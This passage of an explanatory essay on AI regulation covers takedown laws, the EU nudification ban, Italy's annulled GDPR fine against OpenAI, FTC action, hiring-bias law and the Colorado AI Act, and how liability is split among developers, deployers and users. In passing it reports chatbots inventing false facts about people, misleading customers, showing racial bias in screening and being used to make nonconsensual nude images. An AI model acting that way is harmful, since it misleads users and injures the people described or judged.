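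Critics worry that the TAKE IT DOWN Act will lead platforms to remove too much. A platform that wrongly keeps an image risks a $53,088 penalty, but the Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful one in good faith. The Act has no formal counter-notice procedure like the one that lets users contest removals under US copyright law. Someone could use a false complaint to suppress satire or a news photograph. WITNESS raises the same concern about removal systems in general, and wants safeguards for journalism and human rights evidence. The Act does not require platforms to publish figures on removal requests, so it may be hard to find out how often lawful material is removed.

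The European Union has gone further and banned some of the tools. Its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, prohibits AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and also covers child sexual abuse material. It excludes partly nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts, so it too would not cover the bikini pictures of adults.

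### Italy's fine against OpenAI

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to imposing a general duty to be accurate about people. It requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, partly because it gave false information about people. The Garante let the service return four weeks later, after OpenAI added ways to object to the use of personal data for training and to request deletion of false information. OpenAI said it could not yet correct errors. The right to correction suits a database, where somebody can find and change the wrong entry, but a model has no such entry when it generates a birthday it never learned.

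In December 2024, Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million, the first GDPR fine for generative AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). The regulator found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. ADVANT Nctm's list of the other alleged breaches includes an unreported data leak, an inadequate privacy policy and a lack of age checks, but not inaccurate answers.

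A Rome court suspended Italy's €15 million fine against OpenAI in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the fine the only final enforcement action of its kind in Europe. The court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal. Under the GDPR, a company with a main base in one EU country generally answers to that country's regulator. OpenAI had no EU base when the data leak happened in 2023 but had one in Ireland by the time of the fine, so the court held that Italy no longer had the power to judge it. The marketing news site PPC Land (2026) stresses that the ruling did not clear OpenAI of the breaches. Irish scrutiny of the company continues, according to Gupta's *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026* (2024).

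The case therefore does not settle whether a developer may train on personal data, or what the developer must do when a model generates false information about someone.

### Consumer protection

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, so it doesn't show that either company broke the law.

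The FTC is using its existing general power over unfair or deceptive practices to regulate AI. Deception covers what a company tells customers about its product. In early 2025 the agency finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer, and the company paid $193,000. A deception case is harder to bring against a developer that warns users about mistakes. The FTC would probably have to argue instead that the product is unfair, meaning it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

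Either approach works best for people who use the product. It works less well for a solar company that loses customers because of a false search summary, or a novelist whose book is in the training data, because neither is a customer whom the developer misled.

### Why bias law reaches employers first

US discrimination law applies mainly to whoever makes the decision, so an employer that uses a model to reject applicants is responsible for the outcome. An applicant may not have to prove intent, because a practice that disproportionately excludes a group can be unlawful unless the employer can justify it. In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to stop prioritising such cases, but individuals can still sue.

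The companies behind the software are harder to hold liable. In 2024 a judge let the case against Workday proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. A developer that only supplied a general-purpose model to a company like Workday would be one step further from the hiring decision.

Small biases may also go undetected by the usual legal tests. Under a long-standing US rule of thumb, a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate is a warning sign. In Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. That gap would pass the four-fifths test whenever the employer invited more than about 11% of white applicants, though a court could still consider other statistics.

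Colorado tried to put more responsibility on developers. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but never took effect. xAI challenged it, and a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. LawFuel reports that it passed by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) suggests that federal plans to challenge state AI laws probably contributed to the change.

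Colorado's replacement for its AI Act drops the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* says developers and deployers must still keep records and disclose information, and only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 if the attorney general finishes the necessary rules in time, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) says xAI's lawsuit could delay it.

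Rejected applicants should at least learn that software influenced the decision, though they still won't have a matching applicant for comparison.

The EU's AI Act will also place most of the burden on whoever adapts a model for hiring. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a screening tool will take on the provider's duties. The original developer must help, for instance by disclosing known faults, unless it has clearly said that its system is not for high-risk use. The July 2026 amendments also let developers and deployers process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. This removes one obstacle to audits, but nobody has to audit systems that aren't high-risk.

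### Small firms and free speech

One objection to all these rules is that they favour large companies. Google can spread the cost of lawyers and watermarks across a huge number of users, while a start-up can't. Under the 48-hour rule, for example, even a small forum needs someone to handle complaints over a holiday weekend.

The EU has tried to ease the burden on small firms by setting lower maximum fines for them, and its labelling code lets them use other companies' watermarking tools. The Commission says about half of the code's early signatories were small and recent companies. That is weak evidence that compliance is cheap, because many signatories only publish AI content. PPC Land reports that Google also signed the code, but warned that extra complexity could damage Europe's competitiveness. Even if the rules are a burden for Google, they could still hurt its smaller rivals more.

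The effect on speech depends on the type of rule. In August 2025 a federal judge ruled that a California law against deceptive election deepfakes violated free speech, in a case brought by the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris. Article 50 is milder because it doesn't ban any deepfakes, and for obvious satire or art it requires only a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work. Rules about training data restrict speech even less, because they require developers to disclose information without limiting what anyone may publish. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a court brief from an American free speech organisation, supports AB 2013 because the law gives the public information that the companies control. Removal rules carry the greatest risk to speech, because a mistake removes lawful material.

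### Who should be liable?

Only the developer can change a model for everyone who uses it. Google's models guess far less often than OpenAI's when they don't know an answer, so developers evidently have some control over how often their models invent facts. Having to pay for the harm would give them more reason to reduce it, including harm to people who never used the product. However, nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose model. Making developers pay for every error would turn them into insurers, which the court in Walters v. OpenAI declined to do. The risk of liability might also keep a small developer from releasing a useful model.

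The deployer chooses where to use the model and knows what a correct answer looks like there. Air Canada could have asked its chatbot a few questions about refunds and compared the replies with its own policy. Customers also know they can complain to the deployer. But a deployer usually can't inspect the training data or retrain the model, and its contract may prevent it from recovering losses from the developer. If deployers bear all the liability, a local shop could have to pay for a fault that only a developer such as OpenAI can fix.

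Users choose what to do with a tool, so the case for holding them responsible is strongest when they intend harm. Lawful customers use the same voice-cloning function that was used to imitate Biden, and blaming the software's maker could deprive them of a useful product. But malicious users are often anonymous, abroad, unable to pay or, like Kramer, unwilling to pay. When people used Grok to undress others in pictures, changing the product achieved more than blaming users did. Blaming the user also makes little sense when a chatbot misleads an honest user, because that user is the one harmed.

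The EU's ban on nudifying tools applies to a provider if its tool is meant to make nudified images, or if such images are a foreseeable result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A careful provider is therefore not liable merely because someone defeats its safeguards. The ban applies to a deployer only if the deployer uses the tool to make such images. Private users fall outside the AI Act, but national criminal law can still apply to them.

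The same approach could work for false answers and biased decisions. The deployer would compensate the injured person, and could recover the money from a developer that had hidden a known fault or failed to take reasonable precautions. It would still be hard to decide which precautions are reasonable, because a developer can block nudity as a recognisable type of picture, but no filter can recognise every false sentence.

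Revised EU product liability rules, due to apply from 9 December 2026, will cover only some of these harms. They treat software, including AI, as a product, so injured people can claim compensation for a defect without proving negligence. They cover physical and psychological injury, property damage and lost data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss, so a rejected job applicant or a business that lost contracts would need to rely on another law.

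Responsibility for training on creative work without consent falls on the developer and on anyone who supplied it with unlawful copies, because the copying is finished before a deployer or user is involved.
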